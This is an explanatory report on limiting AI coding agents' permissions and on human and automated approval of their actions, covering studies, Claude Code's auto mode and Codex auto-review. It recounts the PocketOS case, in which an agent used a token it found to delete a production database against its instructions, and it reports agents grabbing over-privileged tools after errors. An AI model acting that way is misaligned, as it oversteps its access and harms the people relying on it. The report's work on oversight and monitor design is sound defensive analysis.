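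*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends setting access for each step of a task. One component writes a complete plan, and another carries it out with access only to the tools for the current step. If the plan is to calculate a total and then email it, the agent has no email tool while it is calculating, so a malicious instruction it reads during that step cannot make it send anything. The paper would keep roles as an outer limit on what the agent may do.

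For the checkout job, the agent would have read-only access to the logs until it had found the slow query. It would then have access to the code, the test environment, the database and the mailing system, one at a time. This suits an agent with uneven competence better than granting access for the whole job, because a mistake while writing the patch could not affect live orders. But the plan still has to name the right steps. If the tests show that the first diagnosis was wrong, the agent needs a new plan and probably different permissions.

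The permissions an agent needs also depend on which plan it chooses. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that can prepare a report on the company's own computers or send a larger set of records to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every one of its permissions, even though the first does the job with less disclosure. Similarly, the shop's agent might be able to speed up the page by changing the code to store the query's results temporarily, without touching the production database. A system that only trims the permissions of a given plan would not find these alternatives.

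### Finer permissions

A quarter of the unnecessary grants in Noyan's test were for reading the database. Noyan blames the permission more than the classifier, because the permission covers both harmless and confidential data. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a system that can separate the two. Each AC4A permission pairs a resource with an action, and resources form a hierarchy. In a calendar, years contain months and months contain days, so permission to read 2026 also covers March 2026. "Create" can allow new events without allowing changes to existing ones. An agent asked to find room for a meeting cannot delete an existing event if it has only "read" and "create" permissions.

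When the agent makes a call, a function supplied by the application determines which permissions the call requires. AC4A then subtracts the permissions the agent holds and allows the call only if nothing remains. For example, if the agent asks for all events from January 1 to February 15, a calendar that defines permissions by month would require permission to read January and February. If the agent holds only January, AC4A refuses the call because February remains. A calendar that defines permissions by day would require permission to read only the 46 days requested.

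AC4A depends on the application to describe its calls correctly. If the calendar reported that the same call needed only January, AC4A would let the agent read two weeks of February that the user never agreed to share. Someone also has to define a hierarchy for each application. Sharma and Grossman demonstrate the system on a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking. These demonstrations show that it can work but provide no error rates to compare with Noyan's.

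The online shop could use such a hierarchy to let its agent add an index to the orders table in the production database, and do nothing else there. This is far narrower than general write access and would rule out deleting orders. But the same permission would allow both the blocking and non-blocking forms of the index command, unless the shop thought to define them as separate actions.

### Showing the agent what access costs

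Noyan's system and AC4A both restrict the agent from outside. Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, under which the agent would also see how much authority each option requires. It starts with a small baseline of access and can borrow more for a limited time, up to a boundary set by its owner. A ceiling rules out some actions and combinations of actions altogether. Borrowed access uses up a budget that refills over time, and the agent loses all borrowed access if the budget runs out.

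The price per minute is the sum of the access weights times a multiplier that rises as the agent nears a forbidden combination, with a surcharge for repeated requests. More powerful access has a higher weight. In the paper's example, read access has a weight of 1, write access 3 and administrative access 9. The forbidden combination is untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel to the outside. The multiplier is s = 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of that combination the agent has already touched, so it is 1.5 after one of the three and 3 after two. The agent cannot buy access to the third at any price.

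Suppose a coding agent has to repair a public project. It has already read comments from the public, which count as untrusted input, so reading the code costs 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Write access would add a channel to the outside, and reading and writing together would cost 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. An agent that requested both for 20 minutes at the start would spend 240 units. If it read first, requested write access once it knew what to change, and returned both when it finished, it would spend 93 units and hold write access for only six minutes. Parkinson and colleagues chose these numbers as an illustration and leave open whether agents would respond to the prices.

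Agents may not limit themselves to the privileges they need unless told to. The proposal cites *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on 544 tasks with six tools each. Any of the six could do the job, but three had more privileges than it required. To change an employee's manager, for example, an agent could use the normal personnel system or skip that system's checks by writing directly to the database. In more than 30% of cases, six of the 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool before trying all three low-privilege tools. The best three agents did so in fewer than 10%.

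Failures made agents more likely to use high-privilege tools. In the test, the low-privilege tools at first returned temporary errors unrelated to permissions. GPT-5.2, one of the more careful models, chose a high-privilege tool immediately in only five tasks, but did so in another 13 after trying one low-privilege tool and in 35 more after trying two. An agent may therefore leave its excess access unused most of the time but use it when something goes wrong, which is when it is least likely to understand the situation.

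Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same tasks on eight models with a privilege label and a cost from 1 to 10 on every tool. The models could see the costs but had no budget. For Qwen3.5-397B, a large model from Alibaba, the labels halved the rate of premature over-privileged choices, from 38.4% to 19.1%. Labels in the same format that showed each tool's response time instead did not help any of the models, so the improvement came from the information about privilege.

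Much of that improvement was only a delay in using powerful tools. The model now tried each low-privilege tool once first, although a second attempt with any of them would have worked. The share of tasks that it completed without a high-privilege tool rose only from 18.8% to 21.5%. Adding an instruction to prefer the least privilege and to retry at the same level raised that share to 51.1%. Neither experiment included the newest models, which may do better. Even so, labels and instructions cannot replace removing a tool that the task does not need.

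### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its production database on April 24, 2026. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers try out changes, when it came across a credential that did not match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to send a delete command to Railway, the company's hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds and appeared to erase the backups too.

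On Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway recovered the data that weekend, within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation of its behaviour is weak evidence of why it acted, but the guess would fit the sequence of events.

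The task needed access to staging, and perhaps a corrected credential that a person could have supplied. Nothing in Crane's account suggests that the task needed the production database or permission to delete storage anywhere. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone asked for them, but those instructions did not remove its permission to run them.

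Crane and Railway disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token had full power. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the process did not make the right choice obvious.

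Both accounts may be partly right. Abdelwahab describes tokens limited by where they work, but mentions none limited to particular operations, such as managing domains. If PocketOS needed the token for its production domains, one limited to the production environment might still have been able to delete the database there. A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion but could not have managed the production domains. The surest protection would have been a token that could only change domains, which is close to what Crane now demands of hosting providers.

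All the schemes above could have refused this deletion, provided the agent had no way around them. A role limited to staging would not have included production storage. Noyan's classifier would have had little reason to grant the right to delete it, and neither would a user of AC4A. In Parkinson and colleagues' example of elastic least privilege, the ceiling forbids deletion outright. But the PocketOS agent used a token that nobody had given it for the task, and sent its command directly to Railway. Parkinson and colleagues define an agent's authority to include everything it can bring about through credentials within its reach. By that definition, the agent had the authority to delete the production database as soon as it could read the file containing the token.

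A company therefore has to control both the permissions it assigns to the agent and the files and credentials the agent can find. Noyan suggests starting a fresh agent for each task, with only the credentials for that task, and shutting it down afterwards. The domain token would not have been on a machine set up this way.

The elastic scheme's budget would not have helped by itself. Even with the highest weight of 9 and a multiplier of 3, nine seconds of access would use about 4 of the 600 units in the paper's example. The budget limits how long an agent holds its access, so it does little to prevent a deletion, which is over almost at once. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend either excluding irreversible actions from the ceiling or having a person approve each one.

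Railway reduced the damage from such mistakes in another way, by delaying permanent deletion. It already kept volumes for 48 hours after customers deleted them on its website, but not after deletions through the programming interface that the agent used. Railway (2026) announced on May 1 that deletions through that interface would have the same delay. This makes one of the agent's possible mistakes reversible without changing its permissions. Railway's documentation now also advises customers almost never to use the broadest type of token for automated work in production.

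### Access to a resource is not skill in using it

PocketOS is a favourable case for scoping because the task did not need the production database. The checkout job needs it because the agent must change the live orders table to add the index. Even a perfect scoping system would have to allow that change, even if the agent is bad at changing live tables.

Access categories describe resources, and sometimes the actions that an agent may take on them, but not the agent's skill. Noyan's classifier receives the task description and no information about the agent, so if a company replaced its agent with a much worse one, the new agent would get the same permissions. Noyan considers it a strength that the classifier does not need to become more capable as agents do. For the same reason, however, it cannot account for an agent's weak spots. Sharma and Grossman say their system can ensure that an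 agent's action is within its permissions, but not that the action is correct.

Elastic least privilege has the same gap, even though it changes access with experience. If an agent borrows the same permission in task after task, the scheme proposes to the owner that the permission become permanent. Frequent borrowing is evidence that the agent needs the permission, but it could equally come from an agent that keeps getting a step wrong and has to return to it. Parkinson and colleagues warn owners not to treat repeated use as proof that permanent access is safe, but the scheme doesn't record successes or failures to help them decide. Tying access to such a record is a separate approach.

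Defenders of scoping can reply that it limits damage whatever the cause. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege covers accidents and errors as well as attacks. A company can apply it without knowing which of these to expect, and without reliability figures, which are scarce for individual steps.

Suppose, as before, that the agent gets the database change wrong 40% of the time. Suppose also that one mistake in 100 destroys order records, costing $500,000, and the other 99 block purchases for a while, costing $2,000 each. The expected loss for each change is 0.4 × (0.99 × $2,000 + 0.01 × $500,000) = $2,792. If the agent's only permission on the live database is to add an index, it can no longer destroy records, and the expected loss falls to 0.4 × 0.99 × $2,000 = $792. Limiting the permission removes more than 70% of the expected loss, even though the agent makes mistakes just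 as often. The remaining $792 comes from mistakes the permission still allows, and would shrink only if the agent made fewer of them or someone caught them in time.

A company can prevent some of those mistakes by forbidding the actions that cause them. Once it knows that the plain index command may block purchases, it can permit only the non-blocking form. This narrows the gap between resources and skill, but only for mistakes the company already knows about. The agent might still index the wrong column or start the work at the busiest hour of the day. Each new rule also takes effort to write and may block a legitimate task, as Noyan's forbidden combinations did.

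Rules are least useful for the customer notice. The shop can limit the agent to a single message and to customers with recent orders, if its mail service can enforce such limits. Zhou and Zhang describe how limits can be lost between the user's approval and the mail service. A user allows an agent to send one particular summary to one person, but the system issues a credential that permits sending mail in general, and the mail service accepts it for any message. Even if every limit is preserved, someone has to read the notice before it goes out, because limits can't ensure that it is true or that customers will understand it.

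## Human approval of each action

Many agent products require the user to approve each action. The agent can then hold a permission, such as write access to the live database, but cannot use it without that approval. A company can adopt this scheme without reliability figures and without predicting what a task will involve, but it has to assume that the user will notice when an action is a mistake.

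### From proposed call to execution

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that in Manual mode its coding agent, Claude Code, can read files freely but has to stop before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. After the model writes out the exact call, the software around it checks the call against the user's rules. A deny rule blocks the call, an ask rule forces a prompt, and an allow rule lets the call run. The software checks deny rules first and allow rules last, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. If no rule applies and the call does more than read, the user sees a prompt.

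Anthropic gives the example of an approval prompt for a test run, which shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command `npm test`, and four choices. The user can approve the command once, approve it and stop further prompts for commands that begin with `npm test`, approve it and hand later decisions to an automated reviewer, or refuse it. If the user gives a reason for refusing, the agent continues and takes that reason into account. Otherwise, the agent stops.

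The reason for a refusal matters because an engineer who rejects the index command may object to the index itself or only to running the command at midday. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that tools distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach.

If the user chooses "don't ask again" for a file edit, the approval lasts until the session ends. For a shell command, according to Anthropic, the software saves a permanent rule for that project, and approving a chain of commands can save up to five rules. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes "always allow" as the most common way to reduce interruptions and the one with the worst long-term security, because each click expands what the agent may do without asking. Salerno and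 colleagues warn that users may approve repeatedly out of fatigue rather than preference, in which case the saved rule permanently applies a choice the user made because they were tired.

Claude Code offers to save a rule only when the prompt can show everything the rule would allow. Users can also write their own rules, which may cover much more. Suppose the shop's engineer allows every command that begins with the database program's name, to avoid approving each change to the test database. Rules match the text of a command, so this one would also allow the index command on the live database, which may differ from the test version only in the server's address.

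The user can also change how much Claude Code asks by switching modes.

| Mode | What runs without a prompt |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading only |
| Accept edits | Reading, file edits and common file commands in the project folder |
| Plan | Reading, plus exploratory commands that the automated reviewer approves |
| Auto | Everything the automated reviewer allows |
| Don't ask | Only tools the user approved in advance |
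| Bypass permissions | Almost everything |

Since August 14, 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator chose otherwise. Manual mode is still the default for Enterprise customers.

### How often people stop a dangerous command

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because if 99% of the commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve that share of them. To distinguish careful approval from reflexive clicking, researchers need to know which commands the user should have refused.

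Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of a clearly dangerous command replaced one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Given the sample size, the margin of error is about two percentage points. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

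People caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these two figures compare different people. Anthropic doesn't report how it chose when to swap in the dangerous command. If it did so after a set time, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts would include more of those who clicked quickly, and part of the decline would reflect that difference rather than fatigue. Even early in a session, people missed about 83% of dangerous commands, so keeping sessions short would not solve the problem alone.

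Many users have turned off most of the approval prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand, and the share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python. Allowing an interpreter is hardly more restrictive than allowing any command, because a Python program can delete files or start other programs. If both figures are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a rule set practically no limits in it. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

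The 13.6% catch rate applies only to prompts that appear, so these users have less protection than it suggests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, including some of the same cases, the prompt gave too little information about what the command would do. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code that file contains. The reports cover only accidents, so they cannot show how often approval works.

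### How far the result can be trusted

Anthropic sells the alternative to manual approval, and it published these results in the announcement that made that alternative the default. The experiment's design could also have raised or lowered the catch rate. Testers had little reason to protect code that wasn't theirs and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm, so an engineer responsible for the shop's orders would probably check more carefully.

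On the other hand, people tend to be more careful when they know they are being evaluated, and the commands in the study were obviously dangerous. The plain index command looks harmless, so even an attentive engineer would approve it if they didn't know it can block orders on the live table.

Anthropic does not recommend automated review for everything. In its earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it concedes that the automated reviewer is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. The August announcement still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That advice makes sense only if a person who sets out to check one important change does much better than the average tester.

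Two independent experiments found higher catch rates. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half unsafe. People who saw a conventional prompt caught 45% of the unsafe requests. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. Participants who had to decide on each action individually blocked 59.6% of these.

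Part of the difference from Anthropic's result probably comes from how common the bad actions were. They made up half of the requests in one experiment and more than a third in the other, and each participant judged at most 18 actions. Anthropic's testers had to spot one dangerous command in a session that could include more than 50 harmless ones, which is closer to a long coding job.

The catch rate also depends on the action. In Yan's experiment, 79% of participants who reviewed each action stopped the agent from announcing publicly that the user was travelling, but only 12% stopped it from phoning the airport to confirm a flight. Both actions went beyond the task, though the phone call was less serious. An overall catch rate for human reviewers hides large differences, much as an average success rate does for agents.

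### Fewer prompts or better ones

Asking for approval less often did not help users block more overreach in a partial test that was part of Yan's experiment. A model let eight of the required actions through and referred the other ten actions to the user, including all seven that exceeded the task. Participants in this group blocked 53.9% of the overreach, no better than those who had to approve all 18 actions. The sessions took only a few minutes, so there was little fatigue to reduce, and a longer experiment might give a different result.

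A third group set standing rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When a rule asked them about an overreaching action, they approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% among people who were asked about every action. The comparison is imperfect because actions under a "never" rule did not reach a prompt. But most of the overreaching actions that went ahead in this group had been flagged by a rule and then approved by a person.

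Hossain and colleagues tried giving reviewers more information. In one of their scenarios, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then requests approval to send it to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so a reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing where the file's contents came from. Four groups of 20 people saw different versions of the approval prompt.

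| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

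Most of the improvement came from adding information. The gain from organising it around the effect of the action is uncertain, because the statistical interval for that difference includes zero. People also took about twice as long to review the more informative prompts. At 33 seconds each, 200 prompts would take almost two hours, so a company could realistically review only a small share of an agent's actions this way.

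Even reviewers who take the time may check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing agents ran tests and inspected outputs, but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they found varied substantially. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor guide to which steps need another look.

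Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to do so than those who didn't (70% against 43%). These are self-reports from volunteers and cannot show what caused the difference, but they suggest that training staff about the risks may not be enough to ensure close review.

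### Why people reject plans

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. In plan mode, the agent explores the code and writes a proposal, and normally cannot edit the source until the user accepts it. When the proposal is ready, the user can let the agent work under the automated reviewer, approve each edit individually, or tell it to keep planning.

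The two rates measure different things. Sending a plan back is an ordinary part of drafting, and people who use plan mode have often chosen to discuss the work first. Anthropic doesn't report how many rejected plans were faulty, or how many faulty plans users accepted, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch a faulty plan. It does show that people will object when they have an opinion about what they are reading. Users are usually well placed to judge a plan's goal and scope, but to judge a shell command they have to predict its technical effects.

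Wu and colleagues' survey supports this explanation. The most common reasons developers gave for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than requested (51%). Only 34% said they stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. Dangerous commands may be rarer than misunderstandings, though, or developers may fail to notice them.

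For the checkout job, a plan might include adding an index to the orders table overnight and emailing customers beforehand. The engineer could ask whether adding the index will block orders and whether customers need an email. The engineer is less likely to ask these questions when shown a single database command among dozens of prompts.

A person who approved the plan would still need to check the command, because the agent might write the blocking form or connect to the wrong server. In the invoice scenario, the agent similarly departed from clear instructions halfway through. The agent also cannot write a useful plan until it has read the logs. Human judgment would therefore be most useful once the agent has a diagnosis, and again just before it changes the live database or contacts customers.

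### Equal attention to unequal steps

Permission prompts usually depend on the type of action, not on how well the agent performs that kind of step. Suppose the checkout job produces 60 prompts: 40 for test runs, 18 for edits to the code, one for the index and one for the customer notice. An engineer who spends 16 seconds on each prompt, about the median for a conventional prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, will take 16 minutes to review them all. Only 32 seconds will go to the two actions that could directly harm customers. Spending two seconds on each of the other 58 prompts would leave about seven minutes for each of those two.

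The order of the steps makes this worse. The index and the notice come after 58 other prompts, and by that point in a session Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of dangerous commands. The agent is good at the earlier steps, so nearly all of those approvals would have been correct, and the engineer would reach the riskier steps having learned that approving is safe. The index command may also look familiar, since the engineer has already approved it for the test database.

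A low catch rate also removes most of the expected benefit of a check. In the earlier example, where the agent was 60% reliable on the database change, a perfect check on that step raised the job's success rate from 58% to 96%. With a catch rate of 13.6%, the database change would succeed 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.136 = 65% of the time, and the whole job 63%. The job would succeed 60% of the time with a catch rate of 5%, and 87% of the time with the 76% catch rate that Hossain and colleagues' participants achieved using the most informative prompt. These results are only illustrative because the catch rates come from different kinds of error.

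Developers seem to disagree about which work needs the closest supervision. Wu and colleagues asked how much autonomy developers gave their agents in 11 activities, such as testing, planning and security. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the answers, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. Much of the remaining variation may come from developers adjusting autonomy by activity in different ways. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy did not check requests more closely, and in many activities they approved more actions without close review.

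Developers agreed more when Wu and colleagues asked where agents should stop, with about 65% wanting a check-in before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code. Claude Code users can set up something similar with an allow rule for the test command and an ask rule for the program that reaches the live database, since an ask rule forces a prompt even in auto or bypass mode. But ask rules match the text of a command, so the agent could avoid the prompt, even by accident, if it started the same program in another way. Someone also has to know which steps need an ask rule.

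### When conditions change after approval

An approval reflects what the reviewer knew at the time, and the agent may not act on it until later. Suppose the engineer approves the index command for 3 a.m., along with a notice that checkout will be unavailable for ten minutes then. The tests take much longer than expected, and the agent doesn't reach the database until noon. The command and the table haven't changed, and both approvals are still on record, but the command would now block orders at a busy time and the notice would be false.

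Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes commit-time authorization to deal with such cases. Under this rule, the system that makes a change permanent, such as the database or the mail service, must confirm at that moment that the change is still authorised. It needs a justification with five parts:

- an approval that nobody has withdrawn and that hasn't expired
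- evidence that the facts behind the approval still hold, such as the version of the record it applied to
- completion of any steps that had to come first
- an exact match between the approved action and the one about to happen
- a route to execution that nobody has cancelled

All five parts must belong to the same justification, and that justification must pass every check. A weaker system might accept one justification for the first check and a different one for the second. In Santos-Grueiro's example, someone gives approval 3 for a support ticket at version 7. The ticket then moves to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for that version but later withdraws it. The weaker system allows the change because approval 3 is still live and approval 4 provides evidence for the current version, even though no live approval covers version 8.

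Real products have had related faults. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories, all since fixed, from the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered, though nothing had changed since the approval. In one of these, choosing "always allow" for one exact command let the same program run with different arguments. In the other five, the approval still applied after something had changed. For example, someone approved running a script, and the script changed before it ran. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they show that such faults occur but not how common they are.

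A company can't rely on the agent to notice that an approval has lapsed. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks in which the approval, or a fact it depended on, changed partway through, and told them to act only while both still held. Without a signal of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 25 of 36 tasks through an unauthorised action and Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 30, though in some of these cases the models had no way to find out that anything had changed. When they received a notice, the numbers fell to one for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for Claude Sonnet 5.5. When they had a tool for checking the current status instead, GPT-5.6 Sol used it in 34 tasks and took an unauthorised action in only two. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used it in 12 and took an unauthorised action in 22.

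Notices also fail if circumstances change after the agent's last chance to react. LangChain, a framework for building agents, pauses for a person's approval and then executes the call without checking whether circumstances have changed. In tests where they had changed during the pause, all 28 proposed changes went through without valid authority. With a final check, the system refused all 28 in matching runs. The check and the proposed change must happen in a single indivisible operation, because otherwise someone could withdraw the approval between them.

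The check added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took around 50 milliseconds. The company still has to decide which facts each approval depends on. If it records the version of the orders table but not the permitted hours, the index command will still pass at noon. If it records too much, harmless changes will cancel valid approvals. In one test, 16 workers tried to update the same record at once and only one succeeded, because its update changed the version that the other 15 approvals depended on.

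The check must also cover every route to the database. The PocketOS agent sent its delete command directly to the hosting provider, so a check in the agent's own software would not have stopped it. Commit-time authorization also does not catch unwise approvals. If the engineer approved the blocking form of the index command for 3 a.m. and nothing has changed by then, the database will run it and customers won't be able to place orders until it finishes.

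## Approval by a second model

An automated reviewer's attention doesn't decline over a long session, and the user can do something else while the reviewer checks the agent's tool calls. Auto mode in Claude Code is the best-documented example. It appeared in March 2026 and, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, was at first a research preview for Team plans. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, new terminal sessions in recent versions start in auto mode on every plan, so Enterprise customers have Manual mode as the default only if they use an older version or choose it.

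### How auto mode sorts tool calls

Many of the agent's tool calls never reach the reviewer. In the original design, described in Anthropic's engineering post, the agent can read and search files without review, and do anything the user's narrower allow rules cover. It can also edit files inside the project folder, because the user can inspect and undo those edits later through version control. The reviewer handles the rest, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere. Auto mode suspends very broad allow rules, such as one that permits any Python command, because they would let the riskiest commands skip review.

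The reviewer makes a fast first pass, answering yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to block when in doubt. The call runs immediately if the reviewer clears it. Otherwise, the same model rereads the same material, reasons step by step, and makes the final decision.

In March the reviewer was Claude Sonnet 4.6. It read the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools returned. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the reviewer to approve an action, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed. Leaving out tool results kept the reviewer from reading hostile instructions in files and web pages. But without those results, if the agent cancels "job abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it. In Anthropic's tests, a reviewer that also read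 explanations and tool results was worse at catching overreach. A reviewer that read only tool calls missed the least overreach, but it blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

More than twenty rules block actions such as mass deletion of cloud storage, switching off logs and releasing software to production. The reviewer also has to judge whether the user has consented to an action, and it treats anything the agent decides on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them.

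When the reviewer blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route without working around the block. The session continues, and a mistaken block usually requires just one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets approval prompts again. The original version ended the session if nobody was there to answer. The current version refuses the action and lets the agent continue.

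These limits catch an agent that keeps trying to do something it isn't allowed to do, but they don't help when an agent makes a single mistake that the reviewer allows. The PocketOS agent deleted the production database with a single call.

### The first measurements

Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its own employees and on 52 real cases in which Claude had overreached. The fast pass alone would have blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of the overreaching ones. Adding the second pass cut wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

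Auto mode balances wrong blocks against misses in the same way for every call it reviews, although the best balance depends on the step. During test runs, blocking 8.5% of harmless commands would be a constant nuisance. Before a change to a live database, a wrong block means an engineer has to answer one question, and a company might accept more wrong blocks in return for fewer misses.

The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true miss rate for similar actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed, because the cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or a later check flagged it.

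In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes), and the reviewer takes this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history. In other cases, the user had approved something similar earlier, and the reviewer treated that approval as covering the new action too. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix that was worth its side effects.

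The current rules are stricter about consent. According to Anthropic, the user's message has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch for a force-push, and this consent normally covers only one action. A user can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push". But the reviewer rereads those limits from the transcript at every check, so they can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation, and only a deny rule is certain to last.

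### The August comparison with people

In the study of 1,053 paid testers, auto mode's 89% catch rate did not fall as sessions got longer. When Anthropic compared auto mode's decisions with the testers' command by command, it found that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode allowed.

So 110 of the commands got past both. Requiring approval from both auto mode and a tester for every command would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers had spotted the commands auto mode missed at the same rate as commands in general, they would have caught about 16 of them instead of six. The commands the model missed were apparently harder for people too. A second check by someone clicking through prompts would therefore add very little, though an engineer who studied each command might add much more.

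Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. A model graded sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged for review, rating how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm, on the level of deleting rows from a production database, occurred without an explicit request in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions.

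Those percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report how many sessions the system flagged in each mode. Suppose it flagged every seriously harmful session but flagged auto-mode sessions 2.6 times as often overall. Serious harm would then be equally common in both modes, and the gap would come entirely from the extra harmless auto-mode sessions that were flagged. This could happen if attempts that the reviewer blocked still triggered flags. If the system flagged auto-mode sessions less often, auto mode's real advantage would be larger than the percentages suggest.

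Auto mode was also optional at the time, and people working on production systems had good reason to stay with manual approval, which would put more of the opportunities for serious harm in the manual group. But auto-mode sessions may contain more actions, so a per-action comparison could favour auto mode more. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that switching modes would cut a company's serious incidents by more than half.

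### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's Codex relies on a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses the agent can reach. The agent works freely inside the sandbox but has to ask for approval before going outside it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a separate reviewer agent that answers these requests in place of the user. Turning on the reviewer does not widen the sandbox or give the agent new permissions.

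*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration based on use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the 720 that went outside it and denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three, so a person had to answer three questions instead of 720.

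The Codex reviewer has more information than Anthropic's. It receives tool results and the agent's visible messages, though not its hidden reasoning, and can run its own read-only checks. This helps it identify what a command will affect, but also exposes it to the agent's justification for the command. Codex interrupts the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. The user can then approve a single retry of one exact action, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse it.

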